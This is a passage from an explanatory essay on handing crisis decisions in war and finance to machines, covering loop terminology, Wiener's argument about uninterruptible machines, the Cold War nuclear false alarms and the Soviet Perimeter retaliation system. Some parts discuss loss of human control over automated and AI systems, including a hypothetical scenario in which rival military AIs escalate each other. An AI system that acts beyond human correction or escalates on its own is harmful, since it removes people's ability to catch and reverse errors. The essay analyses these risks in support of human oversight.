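# Automated decisions in war and economic crisis, and the loss of human correction

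## What it means to hand a crisis decision to a machine

In a crisis, machines make some decisions and people make others. For most of the trading day on American stock exchanges, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 (an index of the share prices of about 500 large companies) stops trading in every share for fifteen minutes. Regulators and exchanges agreed on this threshold long in advance, so nobody has to decide on the day. When satellites and radars indicate that missiles are on their way, however, an officer has to judge whether the warning is true, and a head of state has to decide how to respond. A mistake about the missiles could start a nuclear war, whereas a mistaken halt delays trading by fifteen minutes.

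A crisis decision, in war or in the economy, is a choice with grave consequences that someone has to make before the facts are clear, such as whether to retaliate, halt a market or rescue a bank. Delegating it means letting a machine make the decision, or letting the machine's output settle the matter in practice. A legislature can delegate by law, and an engineer can do so through the design of a system. Delegation can also happen through habit, when an official who is free to disagree with a machine gradually stops doing so.

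The machine can be as simple as a fixed rule. The trading halt, for example, has a trigger, a measurable condition that people choose in advance and that sets off an automatic action. Other systems use artificial intelligence (AI), including language models, which learn from text, answer questions and can choose actions when asked. Anyone can read a fixed rule, but it doesn't account for anything left out by the people who wrote it. An AI system can take in far more information, but its output is usually much harder to explain. Either kind can produce a false alarm, a warning of an event that is not happening. In a military confrontation, acting on a false alarm can lead to escalation, a step that makes the conflict more intense or more dangerous.

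### Degrees of delegation

Between a machine that only watches and a machine that acts alone lie several arrangements.

| Degree | What the machine does | What the person does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Gathers data and raises an alarm | Judges the alarm and chooses a response | Human in the loop |
| Advice | Recommends a response | Weighs the advice and chooses | Human in the loop |
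| Approval | Prepares an action and waits | Permits or refuses it | Human in the loop |
| Veto | Acts unless someone stops it | Watches and can intervene | Human on the loop |
| No involvement | Acts | Cannot intervene in time | Human out of the loop |

The names in the last column are old. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli finds "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. Human Rights Watch set out all three terms for weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report counts a weapon with a human on the loop as out of the loop if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. The category therefore depends on what the person can do in the time available, even if the manual describes the weapon differently.

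DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to give up the terms altogether. He objects that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. He also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the person contributes. Someone who presses a "fire" button every time a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is someone asleep at the switch. He is right on both points. The terms are still useful for saying who has to act first, but they don't establish that the person can do the job.

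Each degree also tends to weaken. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows, while a veto depends on vigilance, which fades. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Some of the grimmer evidence for this bias comes from air defence.

It is also unclear how much automation a crisis calls for. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, recommends full automation for tasks that are low-risk or time-critical, human approval for decisions with high consequences, and direct human command for strategic or unexpected situations. This advice is sensible for running a power grid on an ordinary day, but it conflicts with itself when applied to a missile warning. The warning is time-critical, which calls for full automation,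 but it is also unexpected and its consequences could be catastrophic, which calls for human approval or direct command.

### The case for delegation

One argument for handing crisis decisions to machines is that the harm is done before people can meet. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the commander of North American air defence, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop before it could make decisions "at the speed of relevance", in testimony that DiNapoli quotes. He still wanted people to make the ethical choices in certain key areas.

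However, when one side acts faster, the other has less time to decide. Tshilidzi Marwala (2026), in the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, describes a loop in which one country's AI estimates a 70 percent chance of aggression and moves forces into a defensive stance. The rival's AI treats this as a sign of imminent attack and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the first estimate. Marwala presents this as a scenario and cites no case of it, but it shows how automation could create the shortage of time used to justify it. The argument for automating also tacitly assumes that acting wrongly does less harm than acting late. That is plausible for a fifteen-minute trading halt, but it would need a great deal of proof for nuclear retaliation.

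A second argument is that there is more data to monitor than people can read. According to a press report that DiNapoli cites, one source said that the Gospel, an AI system that recommends bombing targets to Israeli analysts, handles data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process". Strictly, this argument supports handing over the reading but not the decision. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a commander who could not have read the data cannot easily check the machine's summary of it and may have little else to go on.

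Automation also makes commitments credible. A threat or a promise works only if others believe it. An enemy may hope that a government will lose its nerve after a first strike, and a depositor may doubt that a parliament will pass a rescue by Monday morning. An automatic response removes this doubt because persuasion cannot stop it.

The commitment argument, unlike the arguments from speed and monitoring, conflicts with human correction, which means a person noticing that a machine is wrong and stopping or reversing its action before the harm is done. Someone who delegates for speed or monitoring would be glad to keep a stop button and would give it up, if at all, with regret. But a stop button is a defect when the purpose is commitment, because an enemy can frighten or persuade whoever holds it. A machine that serves this purpose better therefore leaves people less able to intervene when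 it goes wrong.

None of the three arguments depends on the machine being faultless, because people do badly in crises too. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* describes how stress and overload make people's attention more selective and misjudgements more common, while AI fails when events go beyond the assumptions in its model. Since both are unreliable, much depends on whether one can catch the other's mistakes.

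### What human correction requires

A person can correct a machine only if they notice the error, have the time and authority to act, are willing to use that authority, and can still stop or undo the machine's action. All five conditions are necessary, so plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list of causal power, epistemic access (roughly, being able to see and understand what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions, and holds that oversight is effective if and only if all four are present. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists enough information, enough time and a workable means of stopping the activity.

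People cannot correct a system if they don't notice what has gone wrong. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, steering had passed by accident from the helm to a neighbouring station through the ship's touch-screen control system, which had no AI in it. The crew had the authority and the will to steer their ship, but in the crucial minutes they did not know which station had control. The Navy at first blamed the crew's complacency. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made their errors more likely.

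A person can stop a machine from doing damage only if they can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the damage is done. More information does not always help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control can fail without anyone making a bad decision, when too much data and too many options keep people from deciding before time runs out.

Human authority over an automated system can be unclear, or it can be clear but impractical to use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, warns that if a system does not record who holds control and when control passes to someone else, each party may expect the other to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that an organisation may have every right to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards.

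*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes that an overseer with all the necessary powers is still useless if unwilling to use them. That unwillingness can come from laziness, automation bias or fear of blame. DiNapoli borrows the scholar Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the person at the controls when a larger system has failed. An operator who expects to be blamed has good reason to let the machine's answer stand.

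Finally, the action itself may be irreversible. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. By contrast, an exchange can reopen a market and sometimes cancel mistaken trades, and a government can try to recover money it paid out in error, though this is slow and loses it some political support.

DiNapoli thinks that control does not have to include the power to intervene. He compares four definitions of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate on autonomous weapons, and finds that three of them require an ability to step in. He considers this too narrow and out of line with practice, since at least 30 states use defensive systems with some autonomy. On his own definition, control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", and much of that shaping can happen during design and testing. This is a reasonable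 account of control in general, but it works less well for the errors that make crises dangerous, which designers and testers did not foresee and which human correction is needed to fix.

### A machine too fast to interrupt

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained what would have to be true before it was safe to do without human correction. Later writers have found his answer hard to improve on. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his article in *Science* grew out of a lecture in Chicago in December 1959.

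Wiener began by rejecting the comforting belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that people can interfere with it whenever they like. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It adjusted how it weighted the features of a position in light of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it learned to beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be no use.

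Wiener next argued that being able to stop a machine is not enough, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people may not know when to turn off a fast machine until it is too late. He added that "fast" is relative. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

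From this he concluded that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to interrupt effectively, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

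Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to push the button in a nuclear war. He reasoned that it could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity already, and weapons would have changed in the meantime. It would have to learn from war games, whose rules for deciding who wins may not match what a country wants. The machine might then find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but leads to the nation's destruction.

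Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (reprinted by Today in Science History in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears about automation "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done.

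The reply is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a machine with a will of its own, but a much weaker answer to the argument about purpose. Even if Samuel was right that every aim in the machine came from a person, that person may have written down the wrong aim, and a machine that cannot be interrupted will carry out the mistake to the end. The argument therefore applies to fixed rules as much as to AI. How worrying it is depends on the task. Regulators can state the purpose of a trading halt in a sentence and try the halt out on a bad day, but nobody can write down everything a country wants from a nuclear crisis or hold a trial run.

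### Losing the stop button and losing the vote

People who worry about automated decisions often confuse two losses. The first is the loss of an operator's power to stop a machine. The second is the loss of democratic oversight, the power of voters, legislatures and courts to authorise, examine and undo what the state does. The public may lose this oversight even when officials still fully control the decision.

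A decision can be under public control without being under human control when it takes effect, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a parliament votes, in a calm year, to send every household a payment when unemployment passes a certain level. Officials may then be unable to withhold the payments, but the voters' representatives chose the rule and can repeal it. If a president decides alone and in secret whether to retaliate against an attack, a human has full control of the decision but the public has none.

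Marwala points out that democratic oversight is slow on purpose, so that people can weigh consequences and build legitimacy, and he warns that control over war and peace may pass from elected officials to autonomous systems. That would combine both losses, which need different remedies. He proposes a human buffer, a person who must approve or can stop an action, which might give an officer a few minutes to think, but a parliament needs days. His proposal for auditable records does more for the public, since courts and legislatures can use them afterwards if these institutions survive the crisis and are allowed to see the records.

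Secrecy makes the second loss easy to miss. As DiNapoli reads the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it covers an AI system that nominates targets only if the system is part of a weapon, and no public policy covers the rest. Even if an officer refused every target on such a system's list, voters would still have no published rule for judging how the list was made.

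## The nuclear false alarms of 1960 to 1983

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used machines to watch for a nuclear attack but left the decision to retaliate to people. The machines were radars, satellites and computers running fixed programs, not AI in the modern sense. They repeatedly raised false alarms, and people caught the errors before anyone fired a missile. Writers who want humans to stay in charge often cite these alarms as their best evidence, and they usually credit a lone officer. The American records are good enough to check that account.

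### Satellites, radars and a few minutes

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then picked up the missile, within minutes if it came from a submarine near the coast and several minutes later if it was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from the Soviet Union. Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so whatever causes a false detection by a satellite is unlikely to cause one by a radar at the same time.

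The data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed all of it and sent the results to the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main coastal radar also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare the reports from NORAD's computers with what these sensors were detecting.

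An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, estimated that satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the northern radars about 15. For missiles launched from submarines off the coast, an early radar network gave three to seven minutes. A president gets only part of this time, because officers first have to judge the warning and reach him. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later Secretary of Defense, put the president's share at three to seven minutes. In October 1979 a coastal radar mistook part of an old rocket for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. He later said he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", as quoted in the National Security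 Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Officers weighed warnings in stages, starting with a missile display conference among duty officers at the four posts. If a threat seemed possible, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. According to Hart and Goldwater, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents went on to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

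The large number of false alarms results from a design choice. A satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch also picks up other sources of heat, but making it less sensitive risks missing a missile.

### October 1960: the rising moon

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, as Wright (2015) recounts in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon as it rose over Norway, and the computer classed them as missiles. The 99.9 percent measured how well the echoes matched the program's model of an attack, which evidently did not account for the moon. *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, in Gulf News, reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level.

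Accounts of this alarm usually credit Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, with doubting it. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, he notices that the computer cannot predict where the missiles will land, that other radar sites cannot confirm them, and that there are far too many of them, since American intelligence knew of only four Soviet ICBMs. The details should be treated with caution because this is a popular account, and one of the radar sites that it says did not detect the missiles, in England, was still unfinished in 1960. The National Security Archive, which draws on an official history, says only that the error was discovered quickly and gives no time in minutes.

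### November 1979: an exercise on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a raid of 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count, and the system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. The missiles came from a test of new warning software. Staff at NORAD's base had scheduled a simulated third world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force, and the simulated attack somehow reached the live displays. The press blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, and many accounts still do. General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

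In a memo enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Carter how people had caught the error. Within sixty seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed things that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none of them, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* instead reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

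Ten fighters took off in the meantime, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019) also says both forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. He had a department to defend, but misleading the president in such a memo would have been a strange risk, so his account is probably more accurate.

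The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read that the alarm had never reached President Carter. He complained to Carter that the world could find itself on the brink "without the knowledge of the President", in a message passed on by Secretary of State Vance (Vance, 1979). NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that the command had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

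### June 1980: a failed chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 a screen at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200, and a few minutes later the screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. Brown gave Carter these figures in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

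The fault was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other posts to check its lines to them. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see the error.

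Duty officers at all the command posts doubted the warning within minutes. Hart and Goldwater found three reasons for their doubt: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different numbers. The threat assessment conference still did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC had taken less than two minutes to order its bomber crews to start their engines, before anyone had established whether the warning was true.

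The duty officer at the Pentagon had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered protective measures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later the fault recurred. A program that engineers had installed to intercept false messages failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

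The false alarm on the night of 3 June was probably the one that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Gates recounted that Odom phoned Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dated this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. The later date fits the time of night better, and 2,200 is the sort of number that a chip replacing zeros with 2s would produce, although 250 is not.

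### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that an American ICBM was on its way, followed by four more. The Soviet satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from high clouds during a rare alignment with their orbits.

The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and not yet trustworthy, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. The radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first, and Petrov had to decide without it. It became stronger evidence after several minutes. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or simply did not report it.

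The evidence here is weaker than for the American alarms, because most of it comes from what Petrov and his commander said years later. Petrov recalled that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping the log. He said he received no reward because rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the satellites. Another officer who heard this might have thought it safer to pass on a future alarm.

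The false alarm came three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. A presidential intelligence board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

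How much a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The table shows the expected results over ten million days, first when the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and then when it is 1 in 100, as it might be in a grave crisis.

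| In 10,000,000 days (illustrative) | Quiet period | Grave crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an attack | 100 | 100,000 |
| True alarms | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Chance that an alarm means attack | about 1% | about 91% |

The percentages come from Bayes' rule. If p is the chance of attack before the alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of attack after an alarm is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). The same formula applies to any alarm for a rare event, including the recession indicator that gave a false alarm in 2024.

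The system is equally reliable in both columns and gives nearly the same number of false alarms. A leader who dismisses an alarm in the quiet period is right 99 times in 100, while one who believes an alarm in the crisis is right ten times in eleven and may otherwise start a nuclear war by mistake. False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis because leaders then have the best reason to believe them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the two countries.

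The leader also has to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm, which no instrument measures. If leaders who wrongly fear an attack put that probability at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, the alarm will leave them 91 percent sure of an attack when they should be 1 percent sure. The Soviet leadership may have been making roughly this mistake in 1983.

Suppose a second sensor is as reliable as the first, works independently, and is positioned to see any missiles. If it detects nothing during the crisis, the chance of an attack falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. In the quiet period, both sensors must raise an alarm for the chance to reach the 91 percent that one alarm produces in the crisis. These figures hold only if the sensors are independent. In June 1980 the screens at SAC and the Pentagon both showed missiles, but the numbers came from the same faulty equipment,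 so the second screen was not independent evidence of an attack.

### How much one officer decided

In 1979 and 1980, officers at several posts concluded within minutes that the alarms were false because they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. This did not require unusual courage or perceptiveness. If SAC and the Pentagon had received only NORAD's version, the same officers would have had much less evidence to judge by. But the cross-check still depended on someone comparing the two sets of data and being willing to act on the difference. Brown credited both the system and human judgment when he praised "a system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

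Procedure helped less consistently. It let officers compare what they saw, but it also led to bombers starting their engines and an aircraft taking off after the danger had passed. After June 1980, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error. They noticed some confusion after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

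Petrov's judgement mattered more, because the cross-check that might have settled the question was not yet available. But his main argument came from his training rather than a hunch. He had been taught to expect a massive first strike, and another officer with the same training might well have reasoned the same way.

### Whether an alarm would have led to a launch

In an article for the journal *Survival*, summarised by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues that if Petrov had followed procedure and reported the attack, his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. This is the usual view, but the public evidence for it is weak. The superiors could have asked the same questions as Petrov, and the radars would have had more time to show that no missiles were coming. However, the superiors feared a surprise attack and would have had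 only minutes to decide.

Hart and Goldwater said the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war during its false alarms of June 1980. After a bomber's engines were started, senior civilian and military leaders still had to take many further steps before it could be sent to attack. Auditors from the GAO, which examines government programmes for Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be true, because crews reacted to the false warnings but no one with the power to order an attack ever considered doing so.

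Much of the safety depended on circumstances. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticisms the National Security Archive reports, pointed out that the alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands during a training exercise. Officers convened a threat assessment conference over one of them, whose projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have been detecting real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the alarm.

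In the late 1970s American planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was still in progress. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, believed this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Soviet planners, who feared losing their leaders in a first strike, went further and built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliation.

### Near misses as a sample

People have caught every known false alarm of a nuclear attack in time, but this record would look much the same even if human correction were unreliable. If one alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record. The known cases therefore show that people can catch such errors, but they are a poor guide to how often people would fail.

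The number of difficult cases is also small. Of the 147 possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980, officers escalated only four to a threat assessment conference, and they judged all four correctly. A process that failed three times in ten would still get all four right about a quarter of the time.

Secrecy and missing records also distort the sample. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980, which lasted six seconds and came from the same fault as those in June, until the government declassified Brown's memo. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computer and communications errors might produce false data two or three times a year, but they had kept no record of these errors before June 1980. But readers of the best-known stories may think the system more fragile than it was, because frightening episodes become famous and thousands of routine dismissals do not.

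### Whether better sensors and AI would help

Since machines produced these false alarms, better machines might produce fewer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could combine data from satellites, radars and intelligence faster than analysts can, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude.

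Suppose such a system cut false alarms a hundredfold, from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The illustrative crisis would then have 99 false alarms in ten million days instead of 9,900. This would greatly improve safety if people checked the remaining alarms as carefully as they did in 1980. But 99.9 percent of alarms during the crisis would now be real, so few officers would doubt one. The officers of 1980 also had constant practice at dismissing detections. If software filters out nearly all of these, their successors will get much less practice, and automation bias is likely to grow.

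Engineers could not confirm the lower rate by waiting, either, because 100,000 days is about 274 years. They would have to rely on recorded data and simulated attacks, so Wiener's worry about machines that learn from war games applies here too. A simulation includes only what its designers thought of, and in 1960 the designers had not considered radar echoes from the moon.

AI would also have helped with some of these faults more than others. Software that compared warnings with sensor data could have flagged the messages of June 1980, but so could a fixed rule. NORAD soon added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm for any that reported an attack. The test data of November 1979 would have been harder to catch, because they were designed to resemble a real attack. A system trained on the heat of rocket motors might or might not have misclassified sunlight on clouds as a launch.

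As Agahi points out, an AI system may recognise a missile launch but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat. The missiles from the Kuril Islands were real, and officers had to judge what the Soviet Union was doing with them. Faster analysis could give a leader only a few more minutes to think, unless military planners come to expect a faster response. Orlando warns that newer weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. Orlando would use AI to analyse data and make warning systems more reliable, but would not let it decide on a launch.

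## Perimeter and the proposal for an American automatic retaliation system

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. In 1974 the Ministry of Defence ordered work on a rocket that could carry a launch order across the country after other communications had failed. The system built around it, Perimeter, entered service in January 1985. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. As its builders have described it, Perimeter follows fixed rules and is not AI.

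### How Perimeter works

Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, gave the most detailed account of the system to *Wired*. Perimeter lies dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors a network of sensors for the tremors, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the sensors indicate an explosion, the system checks its links to the war room of the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for a while, probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down, since officials must still be alive to order a counterattack. If the links are dead, it transfers the authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

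According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers in the bunker would then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and set off all the Soviet Union's remaining missiles. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, said in 1993 that the rockets would also broadcast orders to bombers and, through radio relays, to submarines. He added that many of the land-based missiles could fire automatically. If he is right, the officers in the bunker are the last people who could stop those missiles from launching.

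Perimeter formally keeps a human in the loop, but these officers would be underground and cut off from their superiors, and much of what they knew would come from the system they were supposed to check. No public account shows that they could compare the system's output with direct feeds from the sensors, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980.

### Where the accounts disagree

Soviet insiders began to talk about Perimeter in the early 1990s, and their accounts conflicted. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that it would launch every missile automatically once leaders had activated it in a crisis and its sensors had detected light, radioactivity and excess pressure. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the same year that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too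 dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a senior arms adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, called the system "definitely operational" by the early 1980s, though not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, from a leading missile institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic system but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

Later Western accounts of Perimeter give people a larger role in the launch decision. In 1993 Blair described a system that would signal to the rockets by itself if its sensors detected an attack on Moscow and it lost contact with the commanders. By 2007 he was calling it semi-automatic. David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, says that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic version, decided it was crazy, and left the launch decision to three duty officers. The analyst Pavel Podvig also says that a launch needs human action.

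The most likely explanation is that the insiders were describing two designs, a fully automatic one that the leadership rejected and a semi-automatic one that it built. This would explain most of the contradictions, but not Korobushin's.

Russian officials have since confirmed that Perimeter exists, but their statements do not settle how it works. Sergey Karakayev, commander of the missile forces, said in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, has described it as improved and functioning, but he warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective after the American withdrawal from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

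### How automatic retaliation could calm a crisis

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. Without it, a leader who receives an uncertain warning and may be dead in ten minutes has to launch at once or risk never retaliating. With it, he can switch the system on and wait, because retaliation will happen without him if the warning is true, and the system will not launch if the warning is false and no explosions follow.

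Comparing two risks shows when this works. Let p be the chance that the warning is true, and q the chance that retaliation will still happen if the leader waits. Let W be the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and R the harm the leader sees in suffering an attack without retaliating. Launching at once has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, while waiting has an expected harm of p(1 − q)R.

If W and R are equal and the warning is 91 percent likely to be true, as in the illustrative crisis described earlier, the leader's choice depends on q, the chance that retaliation survives the wait. When q is 50 percent, the expected harm is 0.46 of W from waiting and 0.09 of W from launching, so he launches. When q is 99 percent, the expected harm from waiting falls below 0.01 of W, so he waits. The two risks are equal when q is about 90 percent.

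The formula also shows two limits of the argument. First, the system gives a leader a reason to wait only if he trusts it. Second, submarines that can survive a first strike also raise q without such a system, provided that their crews can receive an order or already know what to do.

Perimeter could also help to deter an attack, according to the commitment argument for automation. Retaliation cannot undo an attack and may provoke another, so a leader who cares only about consequences might decide against it once the missiles had landed. In the formula, such a leader sets R at zero and always waits. He would not launch on a false alarm, but an enemy who expects him not to retaliate has less reason to fear attacking.

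### Secrecy, sensor error and calling it off

A retaliation system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recalls, the president's science adviser tells the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody has heard of it. If the Soviet Union built Perimeter mainly to deter, keeping it secret was a mistake. However, the secrecy does not weaken Yarynich's argument, because only the Soviet leaders had to know that they could wait.

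Publicity about a retaliation system also has dangers. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump replied on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

The risk of sensor error is smaller than the Cold War false alarms might suggest. Perimeter detects explosions on the ground, not missiles in flight, so the rising moon and sunlight on clouds, which caused some of those alarms, would not have triggered it. A mistaken launch would require that someone had switched the system on, the sensors reported an explosion, the links to the General Staff failed, and the officers agreed to launch. These conditions are not independent, so requiring all four gives less protection than it seems to. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, when communications are most likely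 to come under attack, and a single accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could set off the sensors and destroy the links at once.

Calling the system off is easy while the General Staff is alive and connected. After that, only the three officers can do it, and only until the command rockets have sent the order. The response also does not depend on the size of the attack. An enemy that had fired one weapon and wanted to stop there would face all the weapons Russia had left, with no government in Moscow to negotiate with.

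### The proposal for an American version

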